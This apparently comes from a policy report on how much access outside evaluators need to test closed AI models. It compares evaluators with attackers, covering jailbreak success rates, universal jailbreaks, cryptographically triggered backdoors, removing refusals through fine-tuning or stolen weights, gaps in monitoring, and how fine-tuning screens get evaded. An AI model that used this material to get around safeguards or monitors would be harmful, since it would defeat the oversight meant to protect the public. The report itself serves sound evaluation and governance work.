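Suppose that, before any testing, a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous fault, and that evaluators never report a fault that isn't there. Let h be the share of such faults that no evaluator can detect through the API, and m the chance that a single evaluator misses a fault that can be detected that way. If a fault exists and the evaluators work independently, the chance that all n of them miss it is h + (1 − h)m^n.

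Nobody knows the real value of h, the chance that a fault is invisible to API-level testing. This example assumes that h is 30% and that m, the chance that an evaluator misses a visible fault, is 50%. If one evaluator finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls from 50% to about 39%. If five find nothing, it falls to about 24%, and more evaluators with the same access could not bring it below 23%. Without the shared blind spot, five clean reports would lower it to about 3%. A clean report from a sixth evaluator with the same access would lower the 24% by less than one percentage point. If the sixth had deeper access and an even chance of catching any fault, a clean report would lower it to about 14%.

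Casper and colleagues worry that weak audits can do harm by leading regulators and the public to trust systems that deserve closer scrutiny. They also expect early auditing practices to persist, so black-box access could become the standard that regulations adopt. They cite Google's 2021 claim, made while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as input/output auditing, than direct access to its source code. At a minimum, they want audit results to come with a clear account of the access and methods used.

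Defenders of API-level testing can accept the arithmetic and still argue that the blind spot does not matter, because malicious customers cannot use a fault that nobody can detect through the API. This argument depends above all on condition 1, that attackers have no access that evaluators lack. Someone who can fine-tune the model, or who has stolen its weights, may be able to use faults that evaluators could not detect.

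The reply also requires condition 2. A customer can't exploit a fault that no input can trigger, but evaluators may miss an input that attackers find by searching harder. Srivastava describes an extreme case in which the model misbehaves only when an input passes a cryptographic check. Both groups use the same interface, but attackers who hold the key can produce such inputs at will, while evaluators without it have almost no chance of finding one. The result rests on standard cryptographic assumptions. It concerns sabotage more than ordinary misuse, because someone would have to build the check into the model. But it means the access in condition 1 has to include secret knowledge of the model as well as the use of an interface.

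The reply holds only if conditions 3 and 4 are also met. Attackers may later get past a limit they share with evaluators today, and some faults, like that of the car in the snow, do harm without any attacker.

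## The case for fitting each test to an attacker

Defenders of API-level testing tend to have a customer in mind, while many of the critics' best arguments concern someone who can fine-tune the model or has stolen its weights. On a third view, no single level of access is right for every test, so evaluators should first specify an attacker and then work with what that attacker would have: the same version of the model, the same safeguards, and comparable time, skill and computing power.

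Too much access can mislead as well as too little. Suppose, with invented figures, that malicious customers make 1,000 attempts a year to break into systems like the practice network, and that 0.1% succeed with the safeguards on. Evaluators who fine-tune a helpful-only version succeed 40% of the time. The first figure says almost nothing about a thief, and the second vastly overstates what customers can do. To add the two dangers together, the developer also has to estimate how often each attacker turns up. If the chance of theft is 5% a year and a thief would make 50 attempts, the expected number of successful attacks per year is

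(1,000 × 0.001) + (0.05 × 50 × 0.4) = 1 + 1 = 2

Half of the total comes from a theft that is unlikely to happen. Tests provide only the success rates, 0.1% and 40%. The other numbers have to come from sources such as records of misuse and reviews of the developer's security, and they are usually much less certain. A test with intermediate access, such as fine-tuning with the classifiers still on, would produce a third success rate that matches neither attacker's.

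### Six attackers

The table applies this idea to six people who might misuse a model that starts out closed.

| Attacker | Access | Safeguards that remain | Matching test | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Prompts, tools and a scaffold of their own, through one or more accounts | All of them: trained refusals, classifiers, account checks, monitoring, bans | The product as sold, with serious attempts to get past its safeguards | Any skilled evaluator with an account, ideally before release |
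| Fine-tuning customer | The same, plus training on their own examples through the developer's service | Screening of training examples, classifiers, monitoring; refusals may weaken | Fine-tune through the same service, then test the result | Evaluators with access to that service |
| Vetted customer | A version that refuses less, for approved work | Identity checks, contract terms, monitoring, some classifiers | The less restricted version as offered, plus a check of the vetting | Evaluators whom the developer approves for that version |
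| Insider | Internal models, possibly unreleased or helpful-only, and perhaps the weights | Internal permissions, logs and monitoring | The most capable internal version, plus an exercise to see whether anyone notices misuse | The developer's staff or embedded evaluators |
| Thief | A copy of the weights | Only trained refusals, until the thief removes them | A helpful-only version, with fine-tuning and the thief's likely budget | The developer, or evaluators with secure white-box access |
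| Holder of released weights | The same as the thief, but for anyone and indefinitely | Trained refusals, until someone removes them; licence terms | As for the thief, with more time and more teams, before release | The same evaluators before release, anyone afterwards |

Attackers of the same kind can have very different resources. The group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 had a customer's access but was backed by a state, so an evaluator who matched only its access would have fallen well short of what the group could do.

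Some of these attackers exist only because of a company's decisions, such as the decision to sell a fine-tuning service. Vetted customers are a fairly recent example. Hurel and colleagues describe Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI launched in February 2026 to give security researchers more permissive models after checking who they are. Someone who fooled the checks would have the same access.

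Evaluators don't always need to run all six tests if they start with the attacker who has the most access. If a skilled team fails even with a fine-tuned, helpful-only model, the evaluators can stop there, unless the product includes tools or data that the test left out. If the team succeeds, the evaluators have to test the other attackers one by one to find out whose access is enough, so this order saves effort mainly on weak models.

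### The rules in force

OpenAI comes close to this view in its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for deciding whether a model could contribute to severe harm and what to do about it. Version 2 (April 2025) separates what a model can do from what people could do with it once the safeguards are in place.

In the first step, OpenAI tries to estimate everything that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get out of the model. Its testers use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses test questions on safety grounds. They should also adjust the test to the access attackers are likely to have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights OpenAI plans to release. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the results and can order further work, such as testing by outside experts.

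The second step applies when a model crosses one of the framework's capability thresholds. Staff list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, match each with safeguards, and report how well those safeguards work. For malicious users, the framework suggests three kinds of argument: that users cannot get past the refusals, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that the people with access can be trusted. The first two suit ordinary customers, while the third is for those who have been vetted. The advisory group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

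This approach only partly covers someone who steals the weights. The first step removes refusals, as a thief could do by stripping out the safety training. But the wording ties fine-tuning to expected access, and a company does not expect thieves to have its weights. A thief who trained the model further for an attack might get more out of it than OpenAI's testers did. OpenAI relies mainly on security to deal with this, and requires stronger security controls for models above its High threshold.

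OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may later get from a model, and says it will reassess as techniques improve. *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's document for European and Californian regulators, repeats the point and adds that the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. The 2025 framework also lists enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights among the changes that can lead to a new assessment of an existing model. In terms of the four conditions, these rules are meant to keep evaluators matched to attackers over time.

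The framework may soon change. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it first outlined in 2023. Version 2 had anticipated an update before any model reached the Critical level. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework.

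Anthropic once had a stricter rule about theft. Under the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, testers had to assume that jailbreaks were possible and that the weights could be stolen, even if the company thought its security was good. They also had to use models without the safety training that could hide dangerous abilities. Anthropic replaced this version with a third in February 2026.

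The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Appendix 3.2 fits the test to the attacker by calling for elicitation that at least matches what the relevant misuse actors could do. Charnock and colleagues describe Appendix 3.3 as requiring companies to assess how well their safeguards work and whether someone could get around them, including under adversarial pressure. A company that followed both appendices would test the model and its safeguards separately, much as OpenAI does.

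The Code is less specific about what outside evaluators should receive. It calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. For monitoring after release, companies must give evaluators the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, along with the chains of thought. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators probably need the same access before release, since the security risks and costs are likely to be similar. They acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways.

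AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristic being evaluated. According to Charnock and colleagues, the forum also recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model whenever its users can. Following this recommendation would close one of the most obvious gaps between evaluators and customers without giving either group access to the weights.

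### Three levels of access for evaluators

Charnock and colleagues turned the Code's three standards into access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time to do the work, and includes everything in the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: inputs and outputs, chains of thought, earlier checkpoints, helpful-only versions, classifiers on or off | System prompt, outline of training topics, list of safeguards and their performance, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
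| AL2 | Grey-box: adds unfiltered fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over sampling, classifier responses | Adds settings used in deployment and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: adds activations, gradients, custom training objectives, full access to classifiers | Adds contents of datasets, full internal reports, filter thresholds, rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | Release decisions that depend on the results |

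AL1 gives more access than its black-box label suggests, because it includes helpful-only versions and control over the classifiers. Hurel and colleagues use the same three labels but describe AL1 as little more than querying the model and reading basic documentation, so "AL1" can be as ambiguous as "black-box".

The time allowances are also longer than evaluators have often had. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they don't have time to design new tests, build a suitable scaffold or repeat runs that went wrong. With so little time, an evaluator might have the same access as the attacker but achieve much less with it.

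The levels depend on the size and risk of a release, so they do not always match the attacker's access. Suppose a company makes a minor update to a model and also lets customers fine-tune it. AL1 could be enough for an update of that size, but it includes no fine-tuning, so the evaluators would have less access than a paying customer. Choosing the level by attacker would lead to AL2.

Even AL2 would not be a perfect match, because it provides unfiltered fine-tuning, whereas a customer's training examples may have to pass the developer's screening. An evaluator can use unfiltered fine-tuning to measure how dangerous the model could become if the screening failed, but has to submit examples through the same service as the customer to test whether the screening works.

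In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues judged that AL2 was "clearly within reach" for leading companies, each of which had offered some parts of it before. They knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model. Goodfire's later work at OpenAI is a step toward such access.

### Keeping the evaluators' access secure

A test that gives evaluators the same access as a thief also gives them something thieves want. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Evaluators can also cause harm without the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to assist with a cyberattack, and that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture.

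Hurel and colleagues worked with 39 experts, including developers, evaluators and security specialists, to identify the risks of each kind of access to a model. They rate changing the model's internals as the riskiest overall, because someone could insert hidden behaviours or remove safety controls. Reading the internals carries a high risk of theft. Querying the model is among the safest kinds of access, though it carries a high risk of jailbreaks and some risk that someone will train a copy on its outputs.

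Fine-tuning counts as changing the internals, so it falls in the most dangerous category on these ratings. But if a company already sells fine-tuning to customers, letting evaluators use the same service should add little risk. The risk increases when evaluators get more than customers do, for example fine-tuning without the screening or the classifiers. Matching access to the attacker being studied can therefore limit leaks as well as improve tests, because only evaluators studying weight theft or released weights need the most sensitive access.

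For those evaluators, Hurel and colleagues recommend keeping the weights in a secure enclave, which shields its contents from the rest of the machine, or in some other setting from which nobody can export them. Fine-tuning would take place in a sandbox. Evaluators would log in with hardware security keys, and their credentials would expire automatically when the work ended. Developers and evaluators would share responsibility for screening staff, reviewing session logs and reporting breaches, and contracts would require evaluators to destroy leftover data.

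Stolen credentials can undo many of these precautions. In August 2025 hackers stole access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, and used the tokens to extract large amounts of data. Attackers could target evaluators' accounts in the same way.

Some of the precautions also make the test worse. Hurel and colleagues suggest limiting API access to defend against theft, but under such a limit an attacker with several accounts may be able to send more requests than an evaluator. Secure enclaves have practical problems. Charnock and colleagues note that they require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large models. The risk ratings are provisional because they rest on expert judgement and a small public record, and some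 of the attacks are still hypothetical.

### Who chooses the attackers

Fitting tests to attackers gives a lot of power to whoever decides which attackers to consider. In the calculation at the start of this section, a developer that leaves out the thief will report one expected attack a year instead of two, even if every test it ran is accurate. Developers also have a reason to leave out attackers whose inclusion might delay a release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, so the same internal group helps decide which attackers matter and whether the model is safe enough to release.

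OpenAI's thresholds for biology show how an attacker can fall between categories. A model reaches the High level if it meaningfully helps a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole process without human help. Helping an expert make a known threat more quickly meets neither definition. A possible reason is that the framework concentrates on harms that people could not achieve with the tools of 2021, and some experts could already make known threats then. Leaving this case out is still the company's judgement, and the cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 included trained scientists working on dangerous viruses.

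The threshold for harm also matters. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold and includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attacker who could kill 100 people therefore falls within the scope of only the second framework.

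One reply is that evaluators always choose an attacker, whether or not they say so. Those who test only the public product are testing what a customer could do, and those who insist on access to the weights are usually testing what a thief could do. If they name the attacker, others can at least object to the choice.

Governments can also take part of the choice away from developers. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, but its document for regulators includes harmful manipulation as one of four risks, so the organiser of a political influence campaign is again among the attackers it considers. OpenAI may still not test for this risk before release. It describes its approach as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may deal with the risk better than evaluating the model beforehand.

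A more cautious answer is to assume the worst, as Anthropic's earlier policy did. If evaluators always test a fine-tuned, helpful-only model, they will usually cover weaker attackers whom nobody thought to list. This works well until the model succeeds at the test, when the developer still needs a list of attackers to decide which safeguards are good enough. The approach also misses attackers whose advantage lies outside the model, such as the platform that passed requests to a competitor when Claude was likely to refuse.

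Outside evaluators could add attackers that the developer did not consider. Hurel and colleagues see identifying new risks as one of the main purposes of outside evaluation, partly because commercial pressure and the pace of development can lead companies to overlook risks. But they also advise evaluators to request only the access they need for an agreed scope. If the developer sets that scope, evaluators may have no way to investigate an attacker it left out. Under OpenAI's framework, the company decides whether a release warrants outside testing, and its advisory group may, but need not, seek independent opinions.

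Publishing the list would let outsiders see which kinds of attacker it leaves out. A full threat model could help attackers choose their targets, and Hurel and colleagues treat such documents as sensitive for that reason. But a developer could publish a table like the one above, listing the kinds of attacker it considered and the test it ran for each, without revealing how any attack works.

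## Whether evaluators and malicious users face the same limits

API-level testing should measure risk best when the attacker is an ordinary customer, because nobody outside the company has the weights, and evaluators and attackers send requests to the same servers. But the two groups may differ in how much time they have, how many attempts they can make and how much help they get. Using the same interface therefore doesn't guarantee that evaluators meet Condition 2, which requires them to search at least as hard as attackers.

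### Testing periods and the number of attempts

The EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, evaluators had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

The evidence for 2026 is mixed. Four private organisations tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June, according to OpenAI's system card (a developer's report on a model's safety tests). But in July some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with new models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said this was partly because companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

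Even a month of testing may leave little time with the final version. OpenAI kept changing GPT-5.6's safeguards in response to testers' findings, so nobody can have tested the final version for the whole period. Charnock and colleagues see a similar problem with the Code's 20 days, because a model may change so much before release that evaluators test something too different from what customers get. Longer tests also take up developers' staff time and can delay a release.

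Malicious users can keep trying for as long as the developer offers the model, and there may be many more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards and that all attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts include at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

If evaluators make 2,000 attempts, they have about an 18% chance of finding a way through. If the public makes 100,000, the chance that somebody finds one is over 99.99%. The most likely outcome, at about 82%, is that the evaluators report no successes and the public later finds a way. The evaluators would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding one first.

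A success rate for single attempts can therefore make a model look safer than it is. A model that withstands 99% of single attempts would withstand a series of 100 only 37% of the time if the attempts were independent. In one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI accounted for this by giving automated attackers a budget of attempts and counting the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. The attackers could adjust their approach after each reply. Like OpenAI's other jailbreak tests of Astra, this one covered only the model's trained refusals.

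### When attempts are not independent

Attempts differ in quality, so expert evaluators can make fewer attempts than the public and still be as likely to succeed at least once. If evaluators make 2,000 attempts and the public makes 100,000, each evaluator attempt has to be 50 times as likely to succeed, for example one in 200 instead of one in 10,000. Evaluators may be that much better than curious amateurs, but the public includes some experts too.

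Attempts also tend to fail together, since a thousand rewordings of one bad idea may all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the safeguards have no weakness findable through the interface, and that if they do have one, one attempt in 5,000 succeeds. The average success rate is still one in 10,000. The evaluators' chance of finding a weakness falls only slightly, to about 16%, but the public's falls from near certainty to 50%.

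In this version, a clean report is also useful because it raises the probability that there is no weakness from 50% to about 60%, which lowers the public's chance of success to about 40%. The first version assumed that everyone already knew the success rate, so a clean report changed nothing.

Safeguards can also fail together. If a model's trained refusals and its classifier each let through one attempt in 100, and their failures are independent, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. If the same attempts defeat both, one in 100 gets through. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers to make their failures less likely to coincide.

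Attackers can share methods, an advantage that the first calculation leaves out. If every attempt were independent, about ten of the public's 100,000 would succeed. But if the first person to succeed posts the method online, others can copy it, and a large share of the later attempts might work. Evaluators can also use methods posted online, but only those that appear before the test ends.

Bans make attempts more expensive. If an account lasts for 20 attempts on average before the developer closes it, 100,000 attempts require 5,000 accounts. OpenAI can also restrict an account without closing it. On accounts it considers high-risk, Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests, including most that could serve either attack or defence. An attacker's later attempts may therefore face stronger safeguards than the first. Attackers can avoid some of these bans and restrictions by developing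 their methods on an open-weight model before trying them on the closed one.

Patches limit how long a successful method keeps working. If the public's 100,000 attempts are spread evenly over a year, the first success comes after about five weeks on average. Once the developer patches that weakness, attackers have to search again, perhaps with a lower chance of success.

Getting past a safeguard once is also easier than getting useful help with a long task. In its threat model for GPT-5.6, OpenAI assumes that serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If an attacker needed a new trick for each of 50 exchanges, and each trick worked 90% of the time, all 50 would work only about 0.5% of the time. OpenAI therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of prohibited request without a redesign.

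OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from its automated searches on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With every safeguard on, the model completed 10.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak at first, and none after OpenAI added further protections. That last result covers only one attack, so it is weak evidence of how well the new protections would work against a different one.

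### The advantages evaluators have

OpenAI gave the private organisations testing GPT-5.6 a special interface that behaved like the product but also showed the classifiers' decisions in real time and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. Attackers usually have to guess why an attempt failed and which safeguard stopped it. Many of the testers had also worked on earlier OpenAI models, so they didn't have to start from scratch. Evaluators who have the developer's permission do not normally lose their accounts for trying to get past the safeguards.

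Developers can also search for jailbreaks on a scale that few attackers could match. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of over 700,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chip, or about what 80 of these chips could provide in a year of continuous use. For Astra, OpenAI estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the search, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. Outside evaluators have much less capacity, and those who share a rate-limited connection may have less than a determined attacker with several accounts.

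Evaluators who can switch safeguards off have a further advantage over attackers, who have to get past a model's protections and use its abilities at the same time. These evaluators can measure what the model can do separately from how hard its protections are to get past. In OpenAI's announcement of Astra's cybersecurity rating, for example, the published results for developing exploits came from a less restricted version than the one most customers use.

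A tester who defeats the safeguards by watching the classifiers' decisions may have found something that an outsider would take months to discover, so ordinary customers may pose less danger than the result suggests. If testers fail even with this extra information, that is stronger evidence of safety than a failure by someone with an ordinary account.

The results for Astra show why such a failure is still not conclusive. Another group of four private organisations tested its safeguards, again with feedback on which requests the system blocked. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to produce help that the policies forbid while leaving the model's ability largely intact. OpenAI's own automated searches, which could also use Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and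 OpenAI then added protections against them. These jailbreaks may not have met the criteria used for the outside testers, or OpenAI may have fixed them before those testers looked. Even so, they are a reminder that a skilled team can miss a weakness that another finds.

### How hard the safeguards are to defeat

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the first system took 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expected that a novice would need far longer.

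This is about a 40-fold increase, but it comes from only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. Basic, widely available methods still worked on some recent ones, and jailbreaks were often much easier to find for subjects other than biology. Some harmful requests needed no jailbreak at all. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to companies' effort in building them.

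Seven hours is also short compared with a model's service life. It would discourage many casual users, but not a criminal group expecting large profits or a state agency with a team of specialists. Once someone publishes a method, the next attacker may again need only about 10 minutes, unless the developer has blocked it.

By February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems, so some of the search for jailbreaks no longer needed an expert. If attackers acquired similar tools, hours of expert time would be a less useful measure of the effort they need, and the number of requests they could send before being banned would matter more.

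The institute also tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI, which responded with improvements. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the jailbreaks appeared to leave its abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block the reported methods before launch, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

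This doesn't necessarily mean that safeguards became weaker after 2025. The seven-hour result concerned biology, while these tests concerned cybersecurity, where harmful requests are harder to separate from legitimate work. OpenAI reports that, on a deliberately difficult set of examples, GPT-5.6's monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity cases. The testers also had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and could see the monitor's reasoning, which attackers cannot.

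OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the GPT-5.6 family. Part of this improvement may come from the choice of prompts, since OpenAI used a fixed set that its attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. SecureBio, which tested both models with safeguards on, found a smaller improvement in biology. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Some answers to the remaining harmful requests would have been more dangerous than others.

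These tests used different subjects, kinds of access and definitions of success, so they can't be combined into a single trend. They do suggest that skilled evaluators with enough time and information usually find a way past the safeguards. A developer therefore learns less from a pass or fail than from an estimate of the effort required. If real attackers avoid attacks that aren't worth the effort, as Apruzzese and colleagues argue, safeguards that take days rather than minutes to defeat could prevent a lot of misuse.

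### More than one interface

Evaluators and attackers may be using different versions of the same API. Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's programme for vetted security workers, relaxes some of Astra's restrictions so that these workers can test whether vulnerabilities are real. It raises Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% on proof-of-concept exploits and from 7.4% to 76.9% on simulated attacks on an organisation's defences. Other restrictions remain. In a separate test of arbitrary cybersecurity requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue.

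By these figures, someone who wants a working exploit would need about 38 attempts through an ordinary account to match one attempt through a vetted account. The comparison is rough, because the tasks represent legitimate security work and a real attacker's requests might look more suspicious. But it gives an idea of how useful a stolen or fraudulently obtained Daybreak account could be to an attacker.

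To make this kind of misuse difficult, OpenAI checks applicants, keeps monitoring their activity and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security, returning them to standard access if they don't. This security makes account theft harder, but it cannot stop members from misusing their own accounts. How often the wrong people get into the programme depends on identity checks and staff procedures, which evaluators cannot test by sending prompts to the model.

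Resellers create a similar gap. Some of the virus researchers in Anthropic's misuse report reached Claude through other companies' services. OpenAI lets businesses that serve many users through its API attach an identifier to each user's requests, so it can act against one person without cutting off the whole business. If a business does not use these identifiers, the developer may have trouble telling whether suspicious requests came from one person or many. The developer would not have this problem with an evaluator who uses an individual account.

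Protections can differ even when the model and the customer stay the same. OpenAI monitors Astra for actions the user did not authorise, but the monitor's coverage depends on the interface. For some requests, it can raise an alert but cannot link the requests into a complete record or stop the conversation. The monitor mainly guards against the model's mistakes, not malicious customers, so these gaps do not show that misuse is easier through those interfaces. But a test through one interface may not reflect the protections on another.

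Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced its release. Anthropic considered the model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks and had given access only to selected testers. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity.

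Fortune (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used leaked information about the company's past practices to work out where the model was. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. It had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

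If Bloomberg's account is right, the group had access that Anthropic meant to reserve for approved testers, but nothing in the reports suggests that it had the weights. An evaluator who tested only Anthropic's public models would have learned little about what the group could do. API-level tests of Mythos Preview itself could have measured that, but would not have revealed the weakness in the contractor's systems that let the group in.

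## Fine-tuning services open to customers

Some customers can change a closed model as well as send it requests. With a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies examples of how the model should respond, and the developer or a cloud company trains the model further on them. The provider runs the altered model on its own servers, and the customer uses it through the API without receiving the weights.

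If evaluators could only send prompts, a customer who fine-tunes the model still ends up with a different model from the one the evaluators tested. An attacker who uses the service then has an option that the evaluators lacked, which breaks condition 1. How much this matters depends mainly on which models customers can fine-tune and whether the training makes those models more capable or only more willing to comply.

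### How the training works

According to OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of prompts with good answers, and OpenAI updates the weights so that the model gives similar answers. OpenAI recommends starting with about 50 examples. Training can take minutes or hours. The customer then receives the new model's name and uses it in requests, as with any other model.

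In Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the company explains that it keeps training cheap with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of numbers. A model's weights form large tables. In the usual version of LoRA, training leaves each table W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Training so few numbers can still make the model behave quite differently.

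In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a way of scoring answers instead of a set of answers to imitate. The model tries the task repeatedly, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Google began previewing this method for Gemini models in its cloud console in September 2026. Either code or another model does the scoring. Because the customer only has to recognise a right answer, the model may learn to do things that the customer cannot.

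### Which models customers could fine-tune in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* notice. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start. Since 2 July, customers must also have used a fine-tuned model within the previous 60 days to start new training. No customer will be able to start new training after 6 January 2027. OpenAI gave no reason in the notice, so the closure is not evidence that the company was responding to misuse.

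Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, has kept its fine-tuning service open but restricts some models. In February 2026, a Microsoft employee announced that existing customers could continue to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (davevoutila, 2026). Fine-tuning for GPT-5 left preview in May, but customers still need approval to use it (Microsoft, 2026).

Google made fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November (*Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, 2026). It also publishes a training exercise, *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, that uses the older Gemini 3.5 Flash.

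The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. After OpenAI's announcement, the software company Tessl wrote on its blog that businesses could still fine-tune Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, but documentation from Anthropic or Amazon would be a stronger source.

| Provider | Closed models | Who can train them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older models, such as GPT-4.1 mini | Customers who recently used a fine-tuned model, until 6 January 2027 |
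| Microsoft (list from May 2026) | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions, o4-mini, GPT-5 | Azure customers, with approval needed for GPT-5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google Cloud customers |
| Amazon | Claude, according to Tessl | Business customers |

The models that customers can fine-tune are mostly well behind the best ones. Microsoft did not move fine-tuning for GPT-5 out of preview until May 2026, about nine months after the date of the GPT-5 version it uses. In spring 2026 a Google customer asked on the company's forum, in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, how to replace a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro that was due to shut down in June, because no Gemini 3 model could yet be fine-tuned. Google did not list fine-tuning among the features of Gemini 4 Carbon, its new frontier model, when the model became generally available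 in November. According to Tessl, OpenAI has confirmed that it won't add newer models to its fine-tuning service before the service closes.

Evaluators who can only send prompts to the most capable closed models, then, may not be missing anything that ordinary customers can do by fine-tuning them. But weaker models with lighter safeguards can still attract people with harmful aims. For example, the bird flu researcher in Anthropic's misuse report used only weaker Claude models.

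### What providers check

In 2023 studies summarised in a policy brief by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), fine-tuning broadly weakened models' refusals, apparently by exposing behaviour the models already had. Providers that let customers fine-tune a model therefore need a way to stop them from training away its protections.

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes three common kinds of check. Providers can screen the training examples, test the resulting model, or filter its outputs during use. Some researchers have also proposed changing the training itself, for example by mixing in examples of safe behaviour.

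Microsoft automatically screens the customer's training examples. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer the type of harm and does not charge for the job. If training goes ahead, Microsoft tests the new model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm, sexual content and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a pass mark, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many of its responses fail. These categories mostly concern what the model is willing to write. A model that a customer has trained to find software flaws better might pass in every category, since finding flaws is also ordinary security work.

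OpenAI also rejects some training files as unsafe before training starts. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, one customer described a rejected file as clean and fully compliant with the rules. Another objected that OpenAI could block a dataset it had accepted a month earlier. These complaints are one-sided, but they suggest that the screening stops some legitimate work and that its results can change over time.

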